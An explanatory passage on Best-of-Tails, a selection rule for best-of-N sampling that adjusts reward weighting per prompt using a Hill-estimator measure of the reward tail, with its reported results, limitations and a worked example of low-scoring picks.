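A reward can also influence responses without further training, as in best-of-N sampling, which picks the response with the highest score. This is risky when the highest scores are unreliable. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule for each prompt according to the shape of the upper tail of its reward scores.

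The method puts scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and applies the Hill estimator to the distance between each of the K highest scores and 1, where K is about √N. The result, κ, is large when some scores come much closer to 1 than the rest of the top group. It then calculates

α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀)
weight = ( 1 + (α − 1) · s/T )^(1/(α − 1))

and picks a response at random in proportion to its weight. Here s is the score, T controls how strongly scores matter, and κ₀ is typically the median κ across prompts. When κ is small, α is close to 1 and the weights grow exponentially with the score, so the best-scoring response usually wins. When κ is large, α approaches 2 and the weights grow only in a straight line.

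Hsu and colleagues tested this on mathematics and multiple-choice problems with three policies, four reward models and up to 1,024 responses per prompt. As the number of responses grew, exponential weights and best-of-N typically improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. Accuracy under the straight-line rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak accuracy than the straight-line rule and did not show the later decline. Results were similar on open-ended requests, where they used a second reward model as a proxy for true quality.

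The method assumes that the shape of the upper tail shows when high scores can't be trusted. Gui and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, because their measure of the spread of top scores predicted harmful selection worse than guessing. They used a different measure and different data, so their results don't test the assumption directly. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 responses and can be misleading when the scores form several clusters.

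The reported results for Best-of-Tails cover average quality, not the worst responses selected, and the rule could make those worse. Suppose a policy writes 16 responses, five scoring 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 and the other eleven scoring 0.20. Then κ is about 1.67, and with κ₀ at 0.6, α is about 1.74. With T at 0.1, Best-of-Tails would pick one of the eleven low-scoring responses about 33% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for exponential weights and 0% for best-of-N. Discarding the lowest-scoring half before the random choice would cut the 33% to about 12%, but this would help only if the low-scoring responses are actually poor.
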